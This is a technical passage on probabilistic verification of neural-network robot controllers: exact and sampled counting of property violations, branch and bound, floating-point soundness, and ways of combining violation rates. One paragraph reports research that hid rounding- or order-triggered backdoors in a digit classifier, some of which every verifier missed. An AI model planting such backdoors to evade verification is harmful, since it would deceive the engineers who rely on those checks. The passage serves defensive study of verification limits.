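How we count undecided cells can also distort a comparison between controllers. Suppose two controllers both violate a property on 40% of the region, but the second has larger weights that make its intervals wider. In the same computing time, the program will usually decide less of the second controller's region. The second controller will then seem safer if we leave out the undecided cells and more dangerous if we count them as violating. We can rank two controllers reliably only when one's upper bound lies below the other's lower bound.

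### Counting violations exactly

Marzari and colleagues remove the uncertainty about wide intervals by using a complete verifier, which reaches a correct yes or no for every query in finite time. For each cell, their algorithm queries the verifier on whether the cell contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. The cell is entirely safe if the first answer is no, and entirely violating if the second is no. If both answers are yes, the cell really is mixed, and the algorithm cuts it in two. An incomplete verifier can make the final count too high because it may fail to rule out violations that don't exist.

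This is how they arrived at 8,951 violating points, or 87.7%, for their miniature network. The figure is exact for the grid of points on which they counted. In the example with $a-0.5b$, a grid with steps of 0.01 contains 4,141 points, of which 1,640 are violating, or 39.6%. With steps of 0.1, 20 of the 55 points are violating, or 36.4%. Both counts are correct, but both differ from the 40% share by volume. If the controller's sensors produce only those grid values, the count is arguably the better figure. Otherwise, the difference is an error caused by the grid.

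### Why exact counting is hard

Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete (read "sharp-P-complete"). The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where each proposed solution is easy to check. A #P-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

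The proof turns a logic puzzle into a neural network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$", and a solution sets each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause is true. A neuron can compute "not $q$" as $1-q$. For a clause whose three parts have the values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the network computes

$$1-\max\bigl(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr).$$

This equals 0 if all three parts are false and 1 if at least one is true. The last layer adds the results for all $n$ clauses, and the property forbids an output of $n$. The puzzle's solutions then correspond one-to-one with the violating inputs. A program that could count violations quickly could therefore also count the puzzle's solutions, and counting those solutions has been known to be #P-complete since 1979.

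The proof depends on the one-to-one match because a translation that only preserved whether a solution exists could change the number of solutions. Such a translation would still be enough to show that the yes-or-no question is hard. The result is also about the worst case. No method is likely to be fast for every network, but we can't tell from this result which robot controllers would take too long to analyze.

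However, exact counting was slow in the 2023 experiments by Marzari and colleagues, which used networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. With two inputs, the count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours, and neither had the count for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. CountingProVe and ε-ProVe, two methods from the same research group, avoid these long running times by sampling, which introduces a small chance of error.

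The two-input times reflect that particular algorithm more than the difficulty of the problem. Dividing the region is useful only when there are too many points to test individually. With steps of 0.001, which Marzari and colleagues say they chose for their main experiments, a grid over two inputs has about a million points, and an ordinary computer can run a network of this size on all of them in seconds.

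### Narrowing the bounds instead of finishing the count

Later methods have made five inputs manageable. ProVe_SLR, a faster successor of ProVe from late 2023, computes exact violation rates for ACAS Xu networks in several hours. The algorithm in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) instead keeps a lower and an upper bound on the rate, as in the worked example, and an engineer can stop it as soon as the two are close enough. The general technique of bounding, discarding what is settled and splitting the rest is called branch and bound.

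The algorithm improves on plain interval splitting in three ways. It works on the largest undecided cells first, because settling them moves the bounds most. Before cutting a cell, it does a quick interval calculation for each input to estimate which cut would help most, avoiding inputs that hardly affect the result. It also replaces intervals with linear relaxation, which bounds each neuron's value with linear functions of the network's inputs. Because these functions preserve the dependence on $x$, the earlier network that computes $2x-x$ gets the correct range of 0 to 1 without any cutting. Some error remains at ReLU neurons that may be on or off. For instance, if a neuron's value $z$ before ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the method uses the line $(z+1)/2$ as an upper bound on the ReLU's output.

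The table shows results for three ACAS Xu networks on the property that Marzari and colleagues also studied. The last two rows are for ProVe_SLR.

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
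| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

After a minute, the bounds of the three networks still overlap or touch. After an hour they are clearly apart, so we can rank the networks by violation rate without an exact count. Boetius and colleagues used an older desktop computer without a GPU, and they took the times for ProVe_SLR from its developers, who had more powerful hardware, so the true difference in speed is probably larger than the table shows.

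They also prove that the bounds are correct whenever the program stops, and that under certain conditions the bounds converge on the true rate. One condition is that the two sides of the comparison are almost never equal. This can fail in a ReLU network, because whole groups of neurons may output zero and leave two scores tied across a region. The program could then keep cutting that region without ever deciding whether it violates the property. The convergence proof covers a variant of the program that regularly cuts the longest side of a cell. The researchers used a different rule for choosing cuts in their experiments, which the proof doesn't cover, but they found the variant to be about as fast.

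The number of inputs remains the main obstacle. In a test with census data, the method handled seven inputs in under 30 minutes but ran past its one-hour limit with eight. Network size had little effect, even with 10,000 neurons in one layer. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks performed no better on this task, so the border between their two outputs may have been as simple as in the smaller networks. If the result carries over to robots, the number of sensor readings would probably make a tight estimate of the violation rate harder to compute than the number of neurons would.

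### Other ways of cutting the region

Boxes fit a slanted border badly. In the worked example, the line $b=2a$ separates the violating inputs from the safe ones exactly, but no finite number of boxes can. Research on preimage approximation uses more flexible shapes. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that lead to it. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) fills a preimage from the inside with polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces at any angle. The polytopes don't overlap, so adding up their volumes gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs that lead to the chosen outputs. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey, gives an example where this minimum is 94.3%. If the chosen outputs are the safe ones, the violation rate is then at most 5.7%.

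The direction of the approximation matters, as it does with undecided cells, because a shape that encloses the safe inputs from outside may include violating ones. Its volume therefore can't prove that a controller is safe on at least a given share of the region. *PREMAP* (2024) describes a later version that runs on GPUs and chooses its cuts to reduce the difference in volume between the approximation and the true preimage. Ordinary verification doesn't require choosing cuts this way, because its result depends only on the worst input.

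Ordinary verifiers have become much faster. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), current verifiers combine linear relaxation with branch and bound and process many subproblems at once on a GPU. Corsi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the tighter methods of computing bounds were hard to run in parallel, but this is no longer a reason to prefer ProVe's plain intervals. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a further cut of 17% to 30% in average running time on 500 problems from two collections of small images. But the search tree still grows exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) points out.

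The progress on images doesn't transfer directly to computing violation rates. The images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, far more inputs than the robot controllers here, but a typical image problem is a yes-or-no question about tiny changes to one picture. A behavioural property covers a large region, and measuring the violating share means working out where the property holds and where it fails across nearly all of that region.

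The fastest verifiers also gain much of their speed by splitting neurons instead of inputs. They consider separately the cases where a ReLU neuron is on and where it is off, so the neuron is linear in each case. Computing a violation rate this way requires the volumes of the two resulting input regions, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't need. Boetius and colleagues note that these volumes take a lot of computation because the regions are no longer boxes. They name neuron splitting as a promising direction for future work, and *BaB-prob* (2025) applies it to probabilistic verification.

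### Proofs about real numbers and controllers that round

The proofs discussed so far treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the robot's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because $2^{53}+1$ can't be stored and is rounded back to $2^{53}$. The reordered sum $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1.

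*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that exposed false proofs from two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the problem remains even if a verifier handles its own rounding correctly, because its bounds hold for the ideal network, but the deployed network may produce a value outside them.

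To demonstrate this, they hid a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A small group of weights performs a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or order of the calculation. The network gives wrong answers when the result has a certain value. One of these networks, running on a GPU, classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one by one. The verifiers detected that backdoor. But all eight verifiers in the study missed a backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the backdoors triggered by order, although the latter never became active in the researchers' test environments.

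Rounding should have only a tiny effect on the violation rate of a controller that nobody has tampered with, because it can change the decision only when two scores are almost equal. If rounding could shift $d$ by one millionth in the worked example, it would affect about 0.0004% of the region, and the rate would still be effectively 40%. Rounding matters more when the claim is that violations never occur, since one wrongly rounded decision would disprove it, or when the buyer doesn't trust the controller's supplier. Boetius and colleagues say their bounds hold with "absolute certainty", but also that they haven't accounted for floating-point errors when adding up probabilities.

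One could instead verify the program code that runs on the robot, including its rounding. The tools for this are still weak. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general program verifiers performed on 912 tasks. In the basic configuration, the tool with the most correct verdicts got 371 right and 121 wrong, with no verdict on the rest. Another tool made no mistakes but solved only 162 tasks. A third wrongly confirmed the property in ten tasks, which is the more dangerous kind of error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a more recent attempt to certify a network's behavior in floating point.

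Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is valid for the deployed network if the propagation uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the robot, and if that order never changes. An engineer could meet these conditions more easily for a small controller, since a network with two layers of 32 neurons can run on a single processor core in a fixed order. The engineer could also require the forbidden action to score lower than a permitted one by more than the largest possible rounding error. This margin slightly raises the measured violation rate, but a cell that passes the stricter test stays safe on the robot's hardware.

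## Estimating the violating share by sampling

Sampling is simpler than most of the methods in the previous section, which reach conclusions about every input in a cell. We draw inputs at random from the property region, run the controller on each one and count how often it breaks the property. This can't prove that violations never occur, but it is fast and works for any network. The count also includes the effects of rounding if the test uses the same hardware and software as the robot.

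### Uniform sampling

Suppose we draw $n$ inputs independently and uniformly from the region, and $k$ of them are violations. Our estimate of the violation rate $p$ is then $\hat p=k/n$. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose their sample sizes with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that such an estimate is wrong by $\epsilon$ or more:

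$$\Pr(|\hat p-p|\ge\epsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

To keep this chance below $\delta$, we need

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01 and $n$ is 26,492. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula. Each draw either violates the property or doesn't, like the toss of a biased coin, so the same 26,492 samples are enough for two inputs or for twelve.

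Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible rate, which makes it wasteful when the rate is close to 0 or 1. The number of violations follows a binomial distribution, so we can instead calculate exactly which rates are compatible with the result. The upper limit is the largest rate $e$ at which $k$ or fewer violations would still have a probability of at least $\delta/2$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}e^{j}(1-e)^{n-j}\ge\frac{\delta}{2}$$

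The lower limit comes from the same calculation for $k$ or more violations. If 530 of 26,492 samples (2%) violate the property, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 1% to 3%, and the exact binomial interval runs from about 1.8% to 2.2%.

When no sample violates the property, the sum reduces to $(1-e)^n$. For a 95% upper bound we set this equal to 0.05, which gives

$$e=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

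If a thousand samples contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. With a million violation-free samples, the bound falls to about 0.0003%, but no finite number of samples brings it to zero.

These guarantees assume that we fix the number of samples in advance and don't stop as soon as the result looks good. We also need more samples if we want several estimates to be right at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of each estimate's chance of being wrong. To estimate the rates of all 45 ACAS Xu networks to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence that every estimate is right, we would divide $\delta$ by 45. That raises the number of samples per network only to 45,525, because $n$ grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

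### Rare violations

An estimate with an error of one percentage point is useless if the violation rate $p$ is 0.01%. For rates this low, we need to look at the relative error, which is typically about $1/\sqrt{k}$ when we find $k$ violations. A relative error of 10% therefore requires around 100 violations, or about $100/p$ samples. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, with $10^{r+2}$ samples for a failure probability of $10^{-r}$.

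The practical number of samples depends on how long each one takes. In their paper on enumerating safe regions, Marzari and colleagues ran small networks on a million samples in about half a second. At that speed, estimating a rate of one in a million to within 10% would take under a minute, and a rate of one in a billion would take about 14 hours. Complete runs of a robot take far longer. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a controller that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs of the Go2, a four-legged robot. Finding 100 failures by plain sampling would take roughly 280,000 runs.

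Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing more of them where violations are likely and giving each of those less weight. The weight is the input's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. Suppose all violations lie in a corner that makes up 0.1% of the region, and 10% of the corner violates the property, so the violation rate is 0.01%. With 10,000 uniform samples, we expect one violation. If we draw half of the samples from the corner and half from the whole region, we expect about 500 violations, each with a weight of about 1/500. The weighted average is still 0.01%, but its relative error is below 5%.

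Drawing half the samples from the whole region is a safeguard called a defensive mixture. If we drew every sample from the corner, we would miss any violations elsewhere, and the estimate would be too low with no sign of the error. The mixture also keeps any single sample from dominating the result, since no weight can exceed 2.

Weighted results are no longer simple yes-or-no counts, so the binomial interval doesn't apply. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. If $\bar Z$ is the weighted average, $\hat V$ the sample variance of the weighted results and $W$ the largest possible weight, then with confidence $1-\delta$

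$$p\le\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}W.$$

In a simulation of a car that must brake behind another car, the gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, whereas the gap for the binomial bound shrank at a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$.

This advantage can disappear when violations are very rare. In the corner example, the last term alone is 0.25% at 99% confidence, so the guaranteed upper bound is 0.26%, even though the estimate of 0.01% is accurate. If 10,000 uniform samples contained one violation, the binomial upper bound would be 0.07%. Importance sampling therefore gives a better estimate here but a weaker guarantee. A tighter formula could lower the bound by only a limited amount, because we still need enough samples outside the corner to rule out violations there.

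Importance sampling can also find failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two such methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain sampling had found none. However, importance sampling requires knowing or learning where to sample, and Webb and colleagues rejected it for neural networks because it scales poorly with the number of inputs.

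They used multilevel splitting instead. This method needs a number $s(x)$ for how close an input comes to breaking the property, with violations at zero or above. For a robot, $s$ could be the forbidden action's score minus the highest other score. The program draws a set of random inputs, keeps for instance the 10% with the highest $s$, and takes the lowest $s$ among them as the first level $L_1$. It copies the survivors until the set is full again and moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. Then it again keeps the top 10%. It continues until the level reaches zero, and multiplies the shares:

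$$p=\Pr(s\ge L_1)\cdot\Pr(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\cdots\Pr(s\ge 0\mid s\ge L_{K-1})$$

Six rounds at 10% each correspond to a rate of one in a million. If 100 steps were enough to make the copies independent, 5,400 inputs per round would give a relative error of about 10%. The program would run the network about 2.7 million times, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

If there are no violations, the level might never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report a rate of zero. A reported zero therefore means only that the estimate was below that threshold. The method could also miss a small, isolated pocket of violations, such as a hidden backdoor, if the inputs around it look harmless, because the samples kept in the early rounds would gather elsewhere.

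### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, the approximate counter that Marzari and colleagues introduced alongside their exact one, combines sampling with an exact count in a small part of the region. One repetition works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs from the current region, keep the violating ones, and find their median along one input variable.
2. Cut the region at the median, so that each side contains about half of the violations. Choose one side at random, with equal probability, and discard the other.
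3. Repeat these steps until the remaining piece, called a leaf, is small enough for an exact counter such as ProVe to finish within a fraction of a second.
4. Scale the leaf's violation rate up to the whole region.

If the leaf has violation rate $v$ after $s$ cuts, and cut $i$ kept a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the volume, the result is

$$2^{s-\beta}\cdot v\cdot\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_s.$$

The factors $\alpha_i$ turn a share of the leaf into a share of the whole region, and $2^s$ makes up for the discarded violations. The small number $\beta$ lowers the result slightly as a safety margin.

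The earlier controller with $d=a-0.5b$, which has a violation rate of 40%, shows how the scaling works. Half of its violations have $a$ below 0.283, so the program would cut there. The left side has 70.7% of the volume and a violation rate of 28.3%, which gives an estimate of $2\times 0.707\times 28.3\%$, or 40%. The right side has 29.3% of the volume and a rate of 68.3%, which also gives 40%. If the program cut at 0.2 instead, it would estimate 20% from the left side and 60% from the right. Both estimates would be wrong, although their average would still be 40%.

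This average is correct for any choice of cuts. A violating input survives each cut with probability one half, so it ends up in the leaf with probability $2^{-s}$, and the factor $2^s$ cancels this. With the safety margin, the average result is $2^{-\beta}p$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches $c$ times its average with probability at most $1/c$. The true rate $p$ is $2^\beta$ times the average result, so one repetition gives a result above $p$ with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$.

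A single repetition gives a very weak guarantee. Marzari and colleagues set $\beta=0.02$, so the probability that its result is too high is only guaranteed to be at most 98.6%. But they run $t=350$ independent repetitions and report the smallest result, which is too high only if all 350 are. The probability of this is at most $2^{-\beta t}=2^{-7}$, or 0.8%. To get an upper bound on the violation rate, they run the same procedure on the safe inputs and subtract the result from 100%.

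They state that the interval between the two bounds is correct with at least 99% confidence, but their argument guarantees only 98.4%. Each bound has up to a 0.8% chance of failing, so by the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is up to 1.6%. Raising the number of repetitions from 350 to 383 would guarantee 99%.

CountingProVe's intervals for the 34 aircraft-avoidance networks were between 2.3 and 4.6 percentage points wide, and each took about four hours to compute. For network 2,7, the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%. The later paper on enumerating safe regions estimates the violation rate for most of the same networks from a million uniform samples each. For network 2,7, this took half a second and gave a rate of 2.65%, with a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points at 99% confidence. CountingProVe draws up to three million samples to place a single cut in these networks,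 so one cut can take more samples than the whole uniform estimate.

All the uniform estimates fall inside CountingProVe's intervals, mostly near the lower end, because the safety margin reduces each bound by a fixed proportion. Even with perfect cuts, $\beta=0.02$ multiplies the safe rate by 0.986, so the upper bound on a violation rate near zero is at least 1.4 points too high. Taking the smallest of 350 results widens the gap further. On another network, with a true rate of 55.22%, a run with $\beta=1.5$ and five repetitions took only 32 seconds but gave an interval from 19% to 84%.

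In principle, a proportional margin helps when violations are extremely rare, because the lower bound could come close to even a tiny rate. But the program needs violating samples to place its cuts well. If it finds none, it has no information about where to cut, many leaves will contain no violations, and the smallest result will probably be zero.

### ε-ProVe

ε-ProVe, the method in the paper on enumerating safe regions, returns a list of boxes instead of a single rate. It divides the region like ProVe but replaces interval propagation with sampling. In each box, it draws 3,500 random inputs and looks at the added output node, which is negative when the controller breaks the property. If no sample is a violation, the program labels the box safe. If all of them are, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tests both parts, stopping after 18 successive cuts.

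The justification is a result on tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If $n$ values are sampled at random from a box, then with probability $1-R^n$, at least a fraction $R$ of the box has values no lower than the lowest one sampled. So if the lowest sampled value is on the safe side, at least a fraction $R$ of the box is probably safe. The reasoning is the same as for the $3/n$ rule. If more than $1-R$ of the box were violating, a single sample would be safe with a probability below $R$, and all $n$ samples would be safe with a probability below $R^n$.

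Marzari and colleagues chose $R=99.5\%$, so up to 0.5% of each "safe" box may consist of violations. For one box and 99.9% confidence, 1,379 samples are enough. For the guarantee to hold for $m$ boxes at once with confidence $\alpha$, they require

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-\alpha^{1/m})}{\ln R},$$

which gives about 3,200 samples per box for 10,000 boxes.

They also checked one result with an exact counter. Of the 252 boxes labelled safe, 250 contained no violations, and the other two had violation rates of 0.03% and 0.05%. The paper gives the permitted limit as 0.05%, but $R=99.5\%$ corresponds to a limit of 0.5%.

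The theorem sets $m$ by the number of boxes the program returns, but $m$ should depend on the number it tests. Suppose a box with too many violations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test, and the program tests 10,000 such boxes and no good ones. About ten will pass. Correcting for ten returned boxes would give a confidence of about 99%, even though every returned box is bad.

With the settings in the paper, the practical effect is small. The chance that a bad box passes is below 1 in 41 million, so the stated 99.9% confidence holds as long as the program tests no more than about 41,600 boxes. In the worst case, 18 levels of cuts produce 524,287 boxes, and the guaranteed confidence drops to 98.7%. Even in that case, about 4,000 samples per box would restore it to 99.9%.

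Enumerating safe boxes with ε-ProVe takes longer than estimating the violation rate from uniform samples, and it measures that rate poorly. The table compares the share of the region outside the safe boxes with the rate from a million uniform samples. The navigation controller has 22 inputs, and the other networks are from ACAS Xu.

| Network | Outside the safe boxes | Time | Violation rate from uniform samples | Time |
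|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,1 | 2.53% | 26.9 s | 0.75% | 0.6 s |
| 2,8 | 2.48% | 9.0 s | 1.94% | 0.5 s |
| 4,9 | 0.38% | 4.3 s | 0.15% | 0.5 s |
| Navigation | 35.28% | 60.6 s | 32.41% | 0.6 s |

Marzari and colleagues describe the result as tight because the safe rate was on average only 1.27% too low. That error is small for a safe rate near 100%, but it more than triples the apparent violation rate for network 2,1 and puts networks 2,1 and 2,8 in the wrong order. As with ProVe's undecided cells, the error arises because many safe inputs lie in boxes that were still mixed when the program stopped.

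A long list of boxes is also hard to interpret. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, RF-ProVe, which aims for fewer and larger boxes. It fits many shallow decision trees to 20,000 labelled samples, takes the boxes from those trees that appear to contain only wanted inputs, and retests them with new samples. On Dubins Rejoin, an aerospace control task, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the wanted inputs with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while ε-ProVe reached 85% with 4,929 boxes before it ran into memory problems. Retesting reduced the share of the volume in RF-ProVe's boxes that was wrong from 3.4% to 0.3%.

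The formula in RF-ProVe's published algorithm gives 1,379 samples per box, which is enough for 99.9% confidence in any one box but not in the whole list. A union bound over 1,024 candidate boxes would require about twice as many samples per box. The measured errors were below the permitted 0.5%, so this too is a gap in the guarantee rather than evidence of bad results.

### Combining samples with bounds

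Several newer methods use sampling for only part of the work. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to find the border between safe and unsafe inputs, and regression trees to divide the input region along it. It then returns a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. A bad sample can make the division less efficient but doesn't affect the guarantee.

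In other methods, the conclusion itself depends on the samples. *BaB-prob* uses sampling to estimate the probabilities of the pieces it gets by splitting neurons, and reports a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all of its test problems. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampled tolerance limits inside a verifier to narrow the range of values each neuron can take. This can settle problems that ordinary verifiers leave undecided, but the answer then holds only with a stated confidence.

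Marzari and Marchesini apply sampling to controllers with a memory, whose actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. They fix the current situation and estimate the share of possible memory states that leads to a forbidden action. For a small navigation task, uniform sampling over all memory values gave 23.87%, but the exact share among states that can occur was 1.44%. Most of the sampled states could never arise from any history, so they train a classifier to reject impossible states and include its error in the guarantee. Their estimate was then 1.42%, with a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. It took 0.03 seconds, while the exact calculation took almost four minutes.

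### A number, a location or a proof

The methods have all been applied to ACAS Xu network 4,3, although on different computers:

| Method | Result | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million uniform samples | 1.41–1.47% | 0.5 s | 99% confidence |
| ε-ProVe | 2,395 boxes covering 97.38% of the region | 19 s | At least 99.5% of each box is safe, with a stated confidence of 99.9% |
| CountingProVe | 1.30–3.61% | 4 h | 98.4% confidence |
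| Branch and bound (Boetius and colleagues) | 1.12–1.75% | 1 h | Certain, apart from rounding |
| ProVe_SLR | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | Exact |

If we only need the violation rate, uniform sampling is the obvious choice for a network of this size. CountingProVe takes far longer and gives a wider interval, and an engineer who can accept its 98.4% confidence can presumably accept the 99% from uniform sampling. Branch and bound is worth the longer run time when the bounds must hold with certainty.

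ε-ProVe takes longer than uniform sampling because it also shows where the controller is safe or unsafe, which engineers can use for retraining or for a shield. For example, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a list of violating regions to retrain a network that certifies which states are safe. The program draws states from those regions and checks each one exactly before training on it. If a region includes some harmless states, the program only wastes a few samples, but if the list omits a region, the violations there remain. A list of safe boxes has the opposite weakness, since a violation inside a "safe" box could go unnoticed.

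Sampling can prove that a violation exists by finding one, but it can't prove that there are none. On network 3,3, a million uniform samples found no violation, which puts the rate below 0.0003% with 95% confidence. ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe after 0.4 seconds, but its 3,500 samples only show that the rate is below about 0.2%, with 99.9% confidence. CountingProVe gave an interval of 0 to 2.54% for the rate after four hours. A conventional verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved in 74 seconds that the network never breaks the property.

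## Combining several properties into one figure

The methods in the last two sections give one violation rate per property. A property set usually contains several properties, such as the twelve joint limits of the Panda arm, but an engineer choosing a controller would like one figure for each candidate. There are several reasonable ways to calculate that figure, and they can rank the same controllers differently.

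### Four ways to combine the rates

Suppose a set has $m$ properties and a controller breaks them at the rates $r_1,\dots,r_m$. The plain mean is the most common summary:

$$\bar r=\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_m}{m}$$

We could also report only the largest rate. A severity-weighted mean gives each property a weight $w_i$ for how much harm a violation would do:

$$\bar r_w=\frac{w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_mr_m}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_m}$$

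The union rate is the share of inputs on which the controller breaks at least one property. If all properties apply to the same region $R$, and $V_i$ is the set of inputs that violate property $i$, it is

$$u=\frac{\text{volume of }(V_1\cup V_2\cup\dots\cup V_m)}{\text{volume of }R}.$$

The list of rates is enough to calculate the two means and the largest rate, but not the union rate, which depends on how far the violations overlap. If a controller breaks two properties at 20% each, the union rate is 20% when the same inputs break both and 40% when no input breaks both. In general,

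$$\max_i r_i\;\le\;u\;\le\;\min\Bigl(1,\;\sum_i r_i\Bigr).$$

The union contains every $V_i$, so it is at least as large as the largest of them. Its size equals the sum of their sizes only if no input belongs to more than one $V_i$.

The controller's design sometimes determines whether one decision can break several properties. The TurtleBot3 takes one action at a time, so if one property forbids turning right and another forbids going straight in the same situation, no decision can break both, and the union rate is exactly the sum of the individual rates. The surgical instrument moves along three axes at once, so a single decision can break several of its limits.

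The plain mean can fall even when the controller stays the same. If a controller breaks its only property at a rate of 24.4%, adding a property that it never breaks lowers the mean to 12.2%. Adding ten such properties lowers it to 2.2%. The largest rate would still be 24.4%, and so would the union rate on a common region, because an extra property can only add violating inputs. A developer could therefore lower the mean by adding easy properties, on purpose or without noticing.

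The other summaries lose information too. The largest rate doesn't change if the controller improves on every property except the worst. The union rate counts a decision once, whether it breaks one property or three. If one controller has a lower rate than another on every property, both means and the largest rate will be lower for it, but the union rate may not be. For example, a controller that breaks each of two properties on 20% of inputs, with no overlap, has a union rate of 40%, while one that breaks both properties on the same 30% of inputs has a union rate of 30%.

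### When the property regions differ

In most property sets, the properties apply to different regions. The TurtleBot3's rule against turning right applies when something is close on the right, and its rule against turning left applies when something is close on the left. A percentage of one region means something different from a percentage of the other, and the regions overlap where there are obstacles on both sides.

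One solution is to choose a fixed reference domain $D$, for example all the inputs that the sensors can produce, and convert each rate into a share of it:

$$\text{share of }D=r_i\cdot\frac{\text{volume of }R_i}{\text{volume of }D}$$

The bounds on the union rate hold for these converted shares, and adding a property can't lower the result.

Suppose each of the two TurtleBot3 rules applies when a different laser reading lies in the lowest fifth of its range. Each region then fills 20% of $D$, the overlap fills 4%, and together they cover 36%. If the controller breaks each rule on 25% of its region, each set of violations fills 5% of $D$. The robot can't turn both ways at once, so the violations don't overlap and the union rate is 10% of $D$. Dividing this by the 36% that the rules cover gives 27.8%, slightly more than the plain mean of 25%.

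The gap can be much wider if one region is larger than the other. Suppose a controller always breaks a rule whose region fills 1% of $D$ and never breaks a rule whose region fills a separate 50%. The plain mean is 50%, but the controller breaks a rule on only 2% of the covered inputs. The two figures are equal if all regions have the same volume and none overlap, and otherwise they usually differ. The violating share of the covered inputs can also be lower than the largest single rate, as it is here, and it can fall when we add a property, because the new region enlarges the denominator. Neither can happen if every rate is measured over all of $D$.

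Sampling also works when properties overlap. We draw inputs uniformly from $D$, run the controller once on each, check every property that applies, and count the input as a violation if it breaks any of them. The 26,492 samples required by Hoeffding's inequality are still enough for an error of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many properties there are, because each input either counts as a violation or doesn't.

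If the property regions fill only a tiny part of $D$, nearly all these samples fall outside them. We can instead pick a region with probability proportional to its volume and draw an input from it. An input that lies in $k$ regions is then $k$ times as likely to come up as an input in one, so we give it a weight of $1/k$. If $b_j$ is 1 when sample $j$ breaks at least one property and 0 otherwise, then

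$$\text{violating share of the covered inputs}\approx\frac{\sum_j b_j/k_j}{\sum_j 1/k_j}.$$

A program could get an exact result by cutting the regions along one another's edges into pieces that don't overlap, then computing the violating volume of each piece. Each rule then applies to all of a piece or none of it, but the number of pieces can become very large when there are many inputs and rules.

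Corsi and colleagues define the violation rate for a whole set of behavioural properties, but they assume a single input domain. The properties in their navigation and aircraft experiments apply to different regions, so the definition leaves open how to combine them into one figure.

### Dilution

The designer's choice of region also affects the rate of a single property. Take the obstacle rule with a threshold of 0.07 m, and suppose a controller breaks it on 20% of the region. If a designer widens the region to 0.5 m and the controller makes no mistakes in the added part, the rate becomes

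$$20\%\times\frac{0.07}{0.5}=2.8\%.$$

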